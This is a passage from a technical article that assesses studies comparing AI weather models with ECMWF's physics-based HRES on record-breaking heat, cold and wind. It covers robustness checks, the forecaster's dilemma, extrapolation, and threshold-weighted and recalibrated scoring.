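If the heat records contained only as much independent information as 1,000 separate cases, the correct bands would be about 13 times as wide, since √(162,751 ÷ 1,000) is about 12.8. The 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has estimated the true number. However, Biegert and colleagues point out that only the forecast errors need to be independent, and that these should depend on each other less than the weather does.

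Wider bands would not necessarily overturn the ranking. All the models forecast the same weather, so an unusually difficult heatwave can raise all their errors together, and the difference between two models may be more certain than either model's error. Testing that difference event by event would show how reliable the ranking is. Zhang and colleagues instead repeated the comparison on other sets of records.

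### Other years, regions and seasons

The 2018 test is a useful check because it uses different weather and a version of GraphCast trained on no data after 2017. HRES again had lower errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on record-breaking events, and the AI models' errors again grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

The main result also holds for a third year, 2022. Biegert and colleagues, who include Zhang, compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and with a newer AI model, Aurora. When they scored only the records that were broken, HRES generally had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind from one to ten days ahead. The ranking changed when they used other scores.

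Zhang and colleagues also divided the 2020 results by three-month season and by region. In the preprint, the regions are the tropics (20° S to 20° N) and the areas north and south of them. HRES predicted records better in every season and region, so it is unlikely that the Siberian heatwave or any other single event produced the whole result. The check is weaker in the south because the main test has few records there, although the extra comparison at 06 and 18 UTC partly makes up for this.

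HRES also performed best when the researchers kept only the largest exceedance per month in each cell. This filter removes only part of the overlap between records, and it keeps only the most extreme outcomes, which makes the test harder for any model that tends to give mild forecasts.

These checks show that the result does not depend on one year, season or region. They provide much less evidence about whether the method itself favours HRES, because they all score forecasts only when a record was actually broken, and most use a different reference for each kind of model.

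### The operational versions

In the main comparison, HRES and the AI models start from different data, and their forecasts are checked against different data. To remove these differences, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using HRES-fc0 to select the records and to measure every model's errors.

The researchers used both datasets because a ranking based on only one set of records could be misleading. Heat and cold records selected from ERA5 were slightly less intense in HRES-fc0, while records selected from HRES-fc0 were more intense there than in ERA5. Such a reversal is normal, because picking the highest values in one dataset also picks places where that dataset happens to run high.

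HRES again had lower errors on records than both AI models, and the AI models' errors again grew with the margin by which the previous record was broken. The extra training for GraphCast's operational version included the 2020 records, but it still forecast them less accurately than HRES did.

The check tests all the models on the same records and against the same reference, which is a strength. However, that reference, HRES-fc0, comes from the same forecasting system as HRES, which weakens the check. If that system has a persistent error, such as making a certain valley too cold, the error can appear in both the forecast and the reference and go unnoticed. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that scoring against this data "arguably slightly favours" the physics-based model. Pangu-Weather had a further disadvantage because its operational version had no extra training on HRES-fc0, so part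 of its error may reflect differences between HRES-fc0 and ERA5 rather than difficulty with records.

### Selecting by forecast instead of outcome

Scoring only the cases that turned out extreme favours models that forecast extremes too often, because false alarms do not count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and write that RMSE on records should not be the only measure. They point out that the models' errors on all weather are similar in size, which suggests that none scores well on records by exaggerating extremes. The precision-recall curves are a better safeguard against this bias because they include false alarms.

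The researchers also compared the errors of HRES and the operational version of GraphCast in only those cases where both models forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This test does not select cases by their outcome. HRES again did better, though on a much smaller set of cases.

This test avoids the forecaster's dilemma but leaves out much of what the study was meant to measure. GraphCast's main weakness is that it often fails to forecast a record, and the test excludes all of those cases, along with false alarms given by HRES alone. It compares only how well the two models forecast the temperature or wind speed when both forecast a record. It also covers only one of the three AI models.

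The result may also depend on which reference dataset the forecasts are compared with. In a similar test of two-day forecasts by Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES and the standard version of GraphCast agreed on a heat record in 1,716 cases. For these same forecasts, HRES had the lower error when measured against HRES-fc0 (0.90 °C, compared with 1.09 °C for GraphCast), but GraphCast had the lower error when measured against ERA5 (1.07 °C, compared with 1.31 °C for HRES).

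## Two explanations for forecasts that are too weak

Zhang and colleagues attribute the AI models' growing shortfall on records to trouble extrapolating, or forecasting conditions outside the range of the training data. Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues disputed this explanation in October 2026. Both groups argue that even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would be too mild on these cases, because the study selected them for turning out extreme.

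The two explanations call for different remedies. A model that cannot extrapolate needs better training data or built-in physics. A model that correctly forecasts the average outcome does not have this fault, but people who prepare for extremes also need to know the range of possible outcomes.

### Learning from examples and solving equations

Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit the examples. The examples do not determine what the network should produce for conditions beyond them, so two networks can give the same outputs on all the training data and very different outputs outside it. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have found this problem in image classification, in predicting how well altered proteins work, and in large language models.

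The equations of a physics-based model hold at 45 °C as well as at 38 °C, so the old record has no special role in its calculation. The AI models' forecasts don't have to obey such equations or conserve energy. The researchers think the AI models "essentially interpolate" between past weather patterns, which would explain the soft cap.

The study says only that this difference "likely explains" the results. This caution is justified because HRES also differs from the AI models in its grid, its starting data and its lack of a training target, and the study did not vary these one at a time. GraphCast's design does not cap its forecasts, because the change it adds to the latest state can be any size, so any cap must come from training.

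Zhang and colleagues also expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same ERA5 data. Wessel and colleagues tested such models directly, as did Van Velthoven and colleagues.

### What counts as extrapolation

With one variable, extrapolation is easy to define. If past temperatures ranged from 20 to 40 °C, 41 °C is outside the range. With several variables, extrapolation usually means predicting for a point outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1.

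Suppose the training data consist of three days: one at 20 °C with wind of 2 m/s, one at 20 °C with 10 m/s, and one at 40 °C with 2 m/s. Their convex hull is a triangle. A new day at 35 °C with wind of 8 m/s is within the past range of each variable but outside the triangle, because no past day was both hot and windy. Forecasting from that day is extrapolation by the convex-hull definition.

This definition stops being useful when there are many variables. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that with more than about 100 variables, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of a realistic dataset. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. To keep new points inside the hull, the number of training points has to exceed roughly

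2^(*d*/2) ÷ *d*

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. The paper also reports a test on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. With 10 features from a trained network describing each picture, 90% of the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30 features, only 1% were.

An AI weather model takes in millions of numbers at a time, but 39 years of six-hourly data contain only about 57,000 states of the atmosphere. The models therefore extrapolate, by the convex-hull definition, on practically every forecast, including the ordinary ones on which they often beat HRES. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform.

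Zhang and colleagues cite this work but use a stricter test, which requires at least one variable to be outside its own past range. In the three-day example, the hot and windy day would not count, but a day at 41 °C would. Every record in their database passes this test for its cell and month.

The stricter test still leaves a gap in the argument, because the authors define extrapolation by a model's input but selected their cases by the outcome. Five days before a record, the atmosphere may be unremarkable in the grid cell where it occurs, so that the record value appears only in the model's output. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

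### Extreme-value statistics and hybrid models

If extrapolation is the problem, a model needs some rule for predicting values outside the range of its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this rule could come from simulated extremes added to the training data, extreme-value statistics, or physics.

Extreme-value statistics is the mathematics of rare high and low values. One of its central results concerns the amount by which values exceed a high threshold. For many kinds of data, if a value passes the threshold, the chance that it does so by more than *y* is approximately

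(1 + *ξy* ÷ *σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* sets how quickly the chance shrinks. A statistician can choose a threshold below the old record, estimate the two numbers from the many past values above it, and then use the formula beyond the record. With *σ* = 1 °C and *ξ* = −0.2, a temperature that passes the threshold has a 33% chance of passing it by more than 1 °C and an 8% chance of passing it by more than 2 °C. It cannot pass it by more than 5 °C.

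This formula gives long-run chances for a place, but a weather forecast must give the chance for a particular day, so someone would have to connect the formula to the current state of the atmosphere. Engelke, who co-wrote the study, works on related methods. In 2024 he and Gloria Buriticá proposed "progression", a rule for extending a statistical relationship beyond the data. All such methods assume something about how the relationship continues, and no one can fully check that assumption against past data.

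Hybrid models take the rule from physics instead. Some keep the equations of motion and use neural networks only to replace the approximate formulas for small-scale processes. Others are neural networks trained to satisfy physical laws as well as fit the data. Zhang and colleagues hope such models will combine the speed of AI with the ability of physical models to extrapolate.

There is little evidence yet that hybrid models do better on records. Wessel and colleagues tested Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a solver for atmospheric motion with learned components. They compared forecasts for 2020 on a coarse grid, using the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up because NeuralGCM does not forecast temperature near the ground. NeuralGCM beat the IFS ensemble at most heat thresholds, but the difference on records was not statistically significant. They scored both systems against ERA5, and this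 tends to favour models trained on it, such as NeuralGCM.

Building physics into the model would also not remove the shortfall in the rival explanation. Forecasts from a hybrid model trained to forecast the average would still be too mild on days selected because they turned out extreme.

### Forecasts of the average

The rival explanation concerns what a single-valued forecast is meant to represent. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) showed that comparisons between forecasters can be misleading when the score does not match what the forecasts are meant to represent. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process generating the values and forecast the true average for each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

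The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96, just below the statistician's 0.97. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median here was less than half the mean because most simulated values were small and a few were very large.

Wessel and colleagues apply this to the study. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the conditional mean, whereas HRES is a single physical simulation that follows one possible course of the weather and may overshoot or miss an extreme. In their view, the study compared forecasts with different targets and treated that difference as a difference in quality.

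Their description fits GraphCast best, since Pangu-Weather and FuXi are trained to predict the median. Wind speeds have a long upper tail, so their median tends to be below their mean, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi should therefore forecast even weaker winds than GraphCast. This effect is hard to see in the two-day forecast errors for record winds, where FuXi did slightly better than GraphCast.

### The forecaster's dilemma

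Judging forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes makes good forecasts look too weak. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager checks the sales forecast only after such days, the forecast will seem too low, even if it is right on average.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can reverse a ranking. In its simulation, each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster reported the predictable part. The "extremist" always added 2.5 to it, a large error when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

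Over all cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues warn that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this problem, because an ideal forecast is right on average whatever value it gives.

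Van Velthoven and colleagues use the same effect to explain why the AI models' shortfall grew. Let *μ* be the ideal forecast of the average, *Z* the outcome and *u* the threshold for counting a case. Over all possible outcomes, the average of *μ* − *Z* is zero. If only outcomes above *u* count, the low outcomes that balanced the high ones are gone, and

average of (*μ* − *Z*) when *Z* > *u* = *μ* − average of *Z* when *Z* > *u* < 0

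Raising *u* removes the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the average of the rest rises or stays the same. The forecast does not change, so the shortfall cannot shrink. This is true whether or not the forecasts are capped.

### A worked example

Suppose that, given everything known today, the temperature in a city in two days follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The old record is 40 °C. The ideal forecast of the mean is 38 °C, and over many days like this one, its errors average out to zero.

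For a normal distribution, the average shortfall on days above a threshold is

*σ* × *φ*(*a*) ÷ (1 − *Φ*(*a*)), with *a* = (threshold − mean) ÷ *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, *φ*(*a*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *a*, and 1 − *Φ*(*a*) is the chance of a value above *a*. The old record is one standard deviation above the mean, so *a* = 1 and the shortfall is 2 × 0.2420 ÷ 0.1587, or 3.05 °C.

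The table also shows an "independent draw", a second temperature picked at random from the same distribution. It stands for a single simulation that follows one possible course of the weather, without further information about which course the real weather will take.

| Days that count | Chance | Average shortfall of both forecasts (°C) | RMSE of the ideal forecast (°C) | RMSE of an independent draw (°C) |
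|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Above 40 °C | 15.9% | 3.05 | 3.18 | 3.76 |
| Above 41 °C | 6.7% | 3.88 | 3.95 | 4.43 |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 4.75 | 4.79 | 5.19 |

The ideal forecast reproduces much of what the study found in the AI models. It is too mild on records, and its shortfall grows almost linearly, by 0.8 to 0.9 °C for each extra degree. It never predicts a record, although records occur on about one day in six. A nearly linear increase in the shortfall is therefore weak evidence for a cap.

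### When forecasts differ from day to day

The example keeps the forecast at 38 °C. In the study, forecasts differed from case to case, and hotter days usually came with higher forecasts, which makes the effect smaller. The simulation by Lerch and colleagues allows for this. In a model like theirs, the ideal forecast falls short by an average of

(*s*² ÷ *S*²) × *D*

where *D* is how far the actual temperature was above the usual average, *S* is the standard deviation of temperature in that place and month, and *s* is the standard deviation of the part that nobody could predict.

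Suppose *S* is 4 °C, *s* is 1 °C for a two-day forecast, and the record day is 12 °C above average. The ideal forecast then falls short by 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75 °C, and its RMSE on such days is 1.22 °C, compared with 1.00 °C on all days. In the comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, GraphCast's two-day error rose from 0.98 °C for all weather to 1.42 °C for heat records. With these assumed numbers, selection would account for about half of that rise.

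Selection would account for much less of the shortfall's growth with the margin. At two days, each extra degree of margin adds only 0.06 °C to the ideal forecast's shortfall. If *s* were 3 °C, as it might be at a much longer lead time, each degree would add 0.56 °C. A steep rise with the margin at two days would therefore suggest that something besides selection was contributing.

In real data, the largest margins may come mostly from places and days with unusually uncertain weather, which would steepen the curve even for ideal forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that such curves mix places, dates and forecast situations in proportions that change with the margin. Neither they nor Wessel and colleagues ran a proper test, which would require estimating the uncertainty of each case and comparing the AI models' shortfall with that of an ideal forecast.

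### Why HRES might still do better

Selection explains why a good forecast can look too mild, but not why HRES beat the AI models. In the worked example, the independent draw has the same average shortfall as the ideal forecast but a larger RMSE (3.76 °C versus 3.18 °C). Simulating one possible outcome instead of predicting the average therefore does not by itself make a forecast more accurate on records. This conclusion and the calculations that follow from it are inferred from the example and do not come from any of the papers.

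HRES may lead on records because it exaggerates extremes. If the independent draw were about 0.75 °C too warm every day, it would match the ideal forecast's RMSE on records, and a larger shift would give it a lower RMSE. But it would then also forecast about 1.7 times as many records as occurred. For 2022, Biegert and colleagues found that HRES forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, but close to the right number of cold and wind records. Exaggeration could therefore explain part of its lead on heat, but it is a poor explanation for its lead on cold and wind.

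Alternatively, HRES may have information that the AI forecasts lack. Suppose this information reduces the standard deviation of what remains uncertain in the example from 2 °C to 1.5 °C. A single simulation drawn from this narrower range has an RMSE of 2.12 °C across all days, slightly worse than the ideal forecast made without the extra information. On record days, its RMSE is 2.54 °C, well below the ideal forecast's 3.18 °C. A moderate advantage in information would be enough to produce the study's pattern, in which HRES is often slightly worse across all weather but clearly better on records.

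Wessel and colleagues found that on days with heat records in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble average in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single simulation, which does not shrink towards the average. But an independent draw from the ensemble's distribution would be above the average only about half the time, even on record days, so HRES must have had some further link to the outcome or have run warmer than the ensemble. Its finer grid is one possible reason, since the ensemble still used 18-kilometre cells that year.

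Other evidence suggests that HRES does not have a large advantage in information. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in each forecast from its calibration errors, HRES and the AI models had roughly the same amount of information about records, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less.

HRES may also benefit from being scored against its own system's analysis, because errors shared by the forecast and the analysis don't show up in the score. These shared errors matter most in the first days, when other errors are still small. In the main comparison, HRES also often had milder values to match than the AI models did, because the study chose the records from ERA5. The proof by Van Velthoven and colleagues does not cover this comparison, because it assumes that the same dataset is used to select the cases and measure the errors.

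The remaining possibility is a real limit of the AI models, and the timing of the gap gives this some support. Selection has little effect when the weather is easy to predict, and Lerch and colleagues found that their extremist no longer won in such conditions. Yet HRES outperformed the AI models most at short lead times, when weather is easiest to predict. Either the AI models fail to use some of the information in their starting data, or the difference in reference data inflates the gap.

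Even if the models have a real limit, it may not be a failure to extrapolate. A model that blurs sharp local peaks would underestimate records, but it would also underestimate strong winds well below the old record. A cap near the old record would not affect moderate extremes, but forecasts would suddenly get worse close to that record. The study's analysis of margins starts at the old record, so it cannot show whether forecasts suddenly worsen there.

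Neither of the October papers rules out a limit. Wessel and colleagues write that AI models may still have trouble beyond their training data, and Van Velthoven and colleagues say their comparison does not isolate a structural cause.

### How well the study answers the dilemma

Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection about selection and included several safeguards. They also point out that scoring only the extreme cases is common in research on AI weather models.

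The first safeguard, the RMSE on all weather, is not very sensitive to exaggeration. In the worked example, making the independent draw 0.75 °C too warm raises its RMSE on all days only from 2.83 to 2.93 °C, but this shift is enough to match the ideal forecast on records. The average bias would reveal such a shift, and HRES had little bias over all weather, but HRES could still be too warm on hot days alone.

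The precision-recall curves are stronger evidence against the averaging explanation. If GraphCast had the same information as HRES and simply forecast the average, it should have the better curve, at least where the uncertainty is similar from day to day. The average would rank the days correctly by risk, while a single simulation would add random noise to the ranking. HRES had the better curve, which suggests that the two models had different information, although the curves also used records from different datasets.

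In cases where both models forecast a record, HRES scored better, although an independent draw should score worse than an ideal forecast of the average. Selecting cases by outcome cannot explain that result. Scoring against HRES-fc0 still might, because changing the reference reversed the result of a similar test by Van Velthoven and colleagues.

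## What happens when the same kind of forecast is scored differently

The April study judged the models mainly by their errors on records that were actually broken. In October 2026, Biegert and three colleagues from Karlsruhe and Marburg, including the April study's first author, Zhongwei Zhang, tested how much the ranking depends on that choice. They kept the forecasts, records and reference data the same and changed only the score. HRES led on the April study's score, while AI models led at longer lead times on a score that also counts false alarms. Neither side had a consistent lead on a score that first corrects each model's systematic errors.

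### The common test

The researchers tested HRES, Aurora and the operational versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. They checked forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022, at lead times of one, three, five, seven and ten days, on the 0.25-degree grid over land outside Antarctica. All four models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, and the researchers scored them against HRES-fc0, as in the April study's check of the operational versions.

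No model was trained on data from 2022. But Aurora's training data included 2018–2020, so some readings that count as records against 1979–2017 were not new to it. The same is true of GraphCast, but the researchers doubt that this changed their conclusions much.

Across all weather, HRES had slightly lower squared errors than every AI model one day ahead. After that, Aurora was best at forecasting temperature, followed by GraphCast, and GraphCast had the lowest squared error for wind more than a week ahead.

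### Error on observed records only

The April study's main score is the average squared error over the cases in which a record fell. With forecast *f*, outcome *o* and old record *r*, it is

error on observed records = Σ (*f* − *o*)² ÷ number of records, over cases with *o* > *r*

For cold, the condition is *o* < *r*. HRES generally did best on this score, as it had in April.

The forecast that minimises this score is the average of the outcomes beyond the record, however unlikely a record is. In the earlier example, where the city's expected temperature is 38 °C and the old record is 40 °C, a forecaster would get the best score by always announcing that average, 41.05 °C.

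This is the forecaster's dilemma again. Selecting cases by the forecasts can also reward exaggeration, as Taggart shows in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021). Suppose a weather agency compares two rainfall forecasting systems only on hours when either forecast at least 20 mm. The team behind one system can then raise its forecast to 20 mm to include hours when it expects to beat the other. The April study's extra check, on cases where HRES and GraphCast both forecast a record, has a similar weakness in principle, though nobody tuned HRES for it.

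### Squared error above a threshold

Taggart's alternative keeps every case. He splits the squared error into one part for values below a threshold and one for values above it. For heat and wind records, Biegert and colleagues use the upper part:

threshold-weighted squared error = average of [(*o* − *r*)₊² − (*f* − *r*)₊² − 2(*o* − *f*)(*f* − *r*)₊]

Here (*z*)₊ means *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For cold records they use the part below the threshold. The next table applies the split to four invented forecasts where the old record is 40 °C.

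| Case | Forecast (°C) | Actual (°C) | Squared error | Part above 40 °C | Part below 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record forecast correctly | 41 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed record | 38 | 42 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| False alarm | 42 | 38 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| No record, none forecast | 36 | 39 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The missed record and the false alarm swap the forecast and actual temperatures, so their squared errors are equal, but the part above 40 °C is three times as large for the false alarm. Taggart explains the score by considering people who each act when the forecast passes their own threshold. Anyone whose threshold lies between the forecast and the actual temperature makes the wrong decision, and their loss is the distance from their threshold to the actual temperature. The part above 40 °C adds up the losses of people with thresholds above 40 °C. Of these people, the ones who decide wrongly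 have thresholds between 40 and 42 °C in both cases. Their thresholds are on average 1 °C from the actual temperature in the missed record, when it is 42 °C, and 3 °C from it in the false alarm, when it is 38 °C.

This kind of loss suits an investor whose profit depends on the outcome, but not someone deciding whether to pay a fixed price for protection. Biegert and colleagues warn against reading the three-to-one ratio as an economic cost.

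The score can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in the overall average. Taggart simulated 10,000 cases for two systems with almost the same mean squared error, 4.14 and 4.02. One system made larger errors at high values, and it scored 3.53 above his threshold of 10, while the other scored 1.36.

### Why the scores disagree

The city example shows how far apart the two scores can be. The table gives the results, in squared degrees, of three ways of forecasting on days like the one described. These figures follow from the example and do not come from any of the papers.

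| Forecast | Error on observed records | Threshold-weighted error, all days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 38 °C, the true average | 10.1 | 0.30 |
| Always 41.05 °C, the average on record days | 0.8 | 5.61 |
| An independent draw from the possible temperatures | 14.1 | 1.27 |

The exaggerated forecast easily scores best when only observed records are counted, but it does badly once false alarms count too. The independent draw, which represents a single physical simulation, has a threshold-weighted error about four times that of the true average. The simulation has no flaws in this example and forecasts records at the right rate, one day in six, but its error is larger because those forecasts usually fall on the wrong days.

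The threshold-weighted error also gives every forecast up to the record the same expected score when the expected temperature is below the record. If the record is 40 °C, for example, a forecast of 39.9 °C scores no better than one of 20 °C, so a model can score well with cautious forecasts.

Biegert and colleagues found that HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models on this score at longer lead times. Aurora generally did best for heat, cold and wind. Pangu-Weather, which generally had the largest errors on observed records, often beat HRES and GraphCast at longer lead times. It missed 94% of cold records and 96% of wind records, so its good scores at those lead times are probably due more to how rarely it forecast records than to skill.

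### Records caught, missed and falsely forecast

The researchers also counted how often each model forecast a record at all. The table converts their rates for heat into numbers per 1,000 actual records, with all five lead times combined.

| Model | Records forecast | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1,521 | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 380 | 268 | 732 | 112 |
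| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES correctly forecast 230 more heat records than GraphCast but gave 692 more false alarms, about three for each extra record. Whether that is better depends on how much misses and false alarms harm the person using the forecast. Aurora was the most selective, and about seven in ten of its heat-record forecasts came true.

Per 1,000 cold records, HRES correctly forecast 513 and produced 432 false alarms, while Aurora correctly forecast 353 and produced 101. All the models did worse on wind. HRES correctly forecast 377 wind records with 617 false alarms, and every AI model correctly forecast fewer than 100.

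These counts explain most of the change in ranking. An average over observed records leaves out HRES's 990 false alarms but includes all of GraphCast's 699 misses. In the threshold-weighted error, false alarms make up 86% of HRES's total for heat, 65% for cold and 77% for wind, while misses make up most of the total for Aurora and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's results are mixed, and on heat its 298 false alarms contribute about twice as much as its 699 misses.

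The penalty for a single false alarm also varies between models, because it grows with how far the forecast passes the record and how far the actual weather falls short of it. Dividing each model's totals by its counts suggests that an average false alarm on heat added about six times as much to HRES's penalty as an average miss did, and about twice as much to Aurora's. HRES's false alarms were therefore large as well as frequent. Their contribution rose strongly with lead time, as one would expect of a single simulation that drifts away from the real weather.

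The results also depend on the area scored. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, HRES went from forecasting too many heat records to forecasting only 364 for every 1,000 that occurred. Both results can hold only if at least three-quarters of the world's heat records in this dataset fell outside the land area used in the main test. Worldwide, Aurora had lower errors than HRES on observed heat records at every lead time, so the April study's own score does not always favour HRES, though HRES still had lower errors on cold and wind records.

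### Recalibrating the forecasts first

Squared error favours models trained to minimise it, and HRES is not trained that way. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by using the same statistical method to turn each model's single-valued forecasts into probabilities, then scoring those probabilities.

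The score they use is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *I*(*z*))² d*z*

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*. *I*(*z*) is 0 for values of *z* below the actual temperature and 1 for all other values. If a forecast gives 38 °C and 42 °C a 50% chance each, and the temperature turns out to be 42 °C, then *F* is 0.5 and *I* is 0 between the two, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 4, or 1 °C. A forecast of 38 °C with certainty would score 4 °C, its absolute error, which is worse because lower scores are better. The CRPS is a proper score, which means forecasters do best on average by giving the probabilities they believe.

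The method takes about 700 forecasts from one year, all for the same model, place and lead time, sorts them from lowest to highest, and pairs each with its outcome. It then finds the probabilities with the lowest average CRPS, under the rule that a higher forecast must never mean a lower chance of exceeding any given temperature. Where the outcomes break this rule, it averages neighbouring cases.

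For example, suppose a model forecasts 34, 35, 36 and 37 °C on four days, and the temperature breaks the 40 °C record on the days with forecasts of 35 and 37 °C. The chance of a record must not fall as the forecast rises, so the method pools the two middle days and assigns chances of 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The model gets credit for the order of its forecasts, even though none exceeded 37 °C. Adding 3 °C to every forecast, or squeezing them all towards their average, would not change the result. Gneiting and colleagues therefore call the score the potential CRPS.

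They showed this with 10,000 simulated cases and several sets of forecasts that all contained the same information. The RMSE ranged from 7.58 for forecasts of the mean to 12.46 for forecasts of the 90th percentile, but the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all of them.

Gneiting and colleagues compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on real forecasts for 2020. GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for air pressure, temperature and wind at all five lead times from one to ten days, but the comparison covered all weather, most of it ordinary. The potential CRPS of HRES was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, which suggests that potential CRPS is a reasonable guide to what a full probabilistic system can achieve.

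### Applying the method to records

For records, Biegert and colleagues subtract the old record from each forecast and outcome before they fit the probabilities, so that zero marks a record in every month. They then count only the part of the CRPS above zero:

threshold-weighted potential CRPS = average of ∫₀^∞ (*G*(*z*) − *I*(*z*))² d*z*

*G*(*z*) is the recalibrated probability that the outcome will exceed the old record by no more than *z*, or not at all, and *I*(*z*) now marks the actual margin. The average includes days without a record, so forecasts that rank ordinary days at the top along with record days do not improve a model's score.

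On this score, HRES did best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. GraphCast and Aurora overtook it on cold records at medium and long lead times, and Aurora did best on heat at ten days. For wind, the differences shrank as the lead time grew. Pangu-Weather generally came last.

Biegert and colleagues conclude that HRES's advantage on records seems to appear only when forecasts are scored on observed records alone. The evidence supports this well for forecasts several days ahead, but less well for the first day or so, where HRES also led after recalibration. Part of that early lead may be because the reference was the analysis from HRES's own system.

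### Information and calibration

The researchers then split the threshold-weighted squared error to see where the differences came from:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always gives the average outcome. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score, and it measures how much information the model's forecasts contain. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. If the average forecast scores 10, the model's original forecasts score 6 and the recalibrated forecasts score 4, then uncertainty is 10, discrimination is 6 (10 − 4) and miscalibration is 2 (6 − 4).

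All the models had similar discrimination, so most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. For HRES, miscalibration rose sharply with lead time and became much larger than for any AI model. Aurora was generally the least miscalibrated.

In the narrow sense used here, a forecast is calibrated if, whenever it gives a value above the record, the outcomes average that value. In the city example, an independent draw of 41 °C fails this test because the temperature on such days still averages 38 °C. A single simulation can therefore realistically represent possible weather and still look badly miscalibrated. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want a physics-based forecast to meet this standard.

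The similar discrimination is hard to reconcile with the April study's precision-recall curves, on which HRES did better. For those curves, the April study used different records for HRES and the AI models, and it shifted all of a model's forecasts by the same number of standard deviations. Recalibration fits every grid cell separately, so unlike a common shift, it can correct GraphCast if the model smooths away more of the heat in a mountain valley than on a plain. The AI models' forecasts may therefore contain about as much information as those of HRES but need more local correction to make it usable. Neither group has tested this explanation.

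### A wider comparison for 2020

Biegert, Allen and Lerch had introduced the threshold-weighted potential CRPS four months earlier with Annika Alber in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on 702 starting times in 2020, using ERA5 as the reference. They included the oceans, added air pressure and 24-hour precipitation, and used a coarser grid of 29,040 points 1.5 degrees apart. Their records came from 1979–2019.

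GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. Its advantage was especially large for precipitation at short lead times. The ranking barely changed as the researchers raised the threshold from ordinary values to records, so they found no sign that AI models lose their advantage when the weather becomes extreme.

This result favours AI models more than the October one does, and several differences in design could explain why. The coarse grid may remove local detail that HRES forecasts well, and the authors warn that regridding can affect the models unequally. ERA5 is also the data the AI models were trained on, although GraphCast still generally led when the team scored operational versions against ECMWF's analysis. The area scored also contributes, since Aurora and GraphCast did better relative to HRES worldwide than on land in the October test.

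The AI models' lead also looks less clear at individual places. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28.2% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. But in 93.5% of combinations, no model was significantly better than all the others, and the AI models did not all significantly beat HRES. These tests could have missed real differences, because one year at one grid point contains few extreme values and a model had to beat every rival separately to count as significantly better than all the others.

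### What recalibration cannot do for records

Both studies fit the recalibration to the same forecasts and outcomes that they then score. This gives every model the best possible correction, even if a real-time forecaster with only past cases could not have known it.

Biegert, Allen, Alber and Lerch checked how much this matters. They fitted the method to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, using HRES and Pangu-Weather because both had forecasts for all three years. For values beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles, the ranking stayed largely the same, with Pangu-Weather generally ahead. But the scores got worse, and the error for air pressure one day ahead was about six times as large as before.

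The check could not distinguish between the models on records. The method gives probability only to values that occurred in the years used to fit it, and those years were part of the archive that defines the records. It therefore gave every new record a probability of zero, whichever model supplied the forecast. HRES and Pangu-Weather received identical scores, which depended only on how much each record was broken by.

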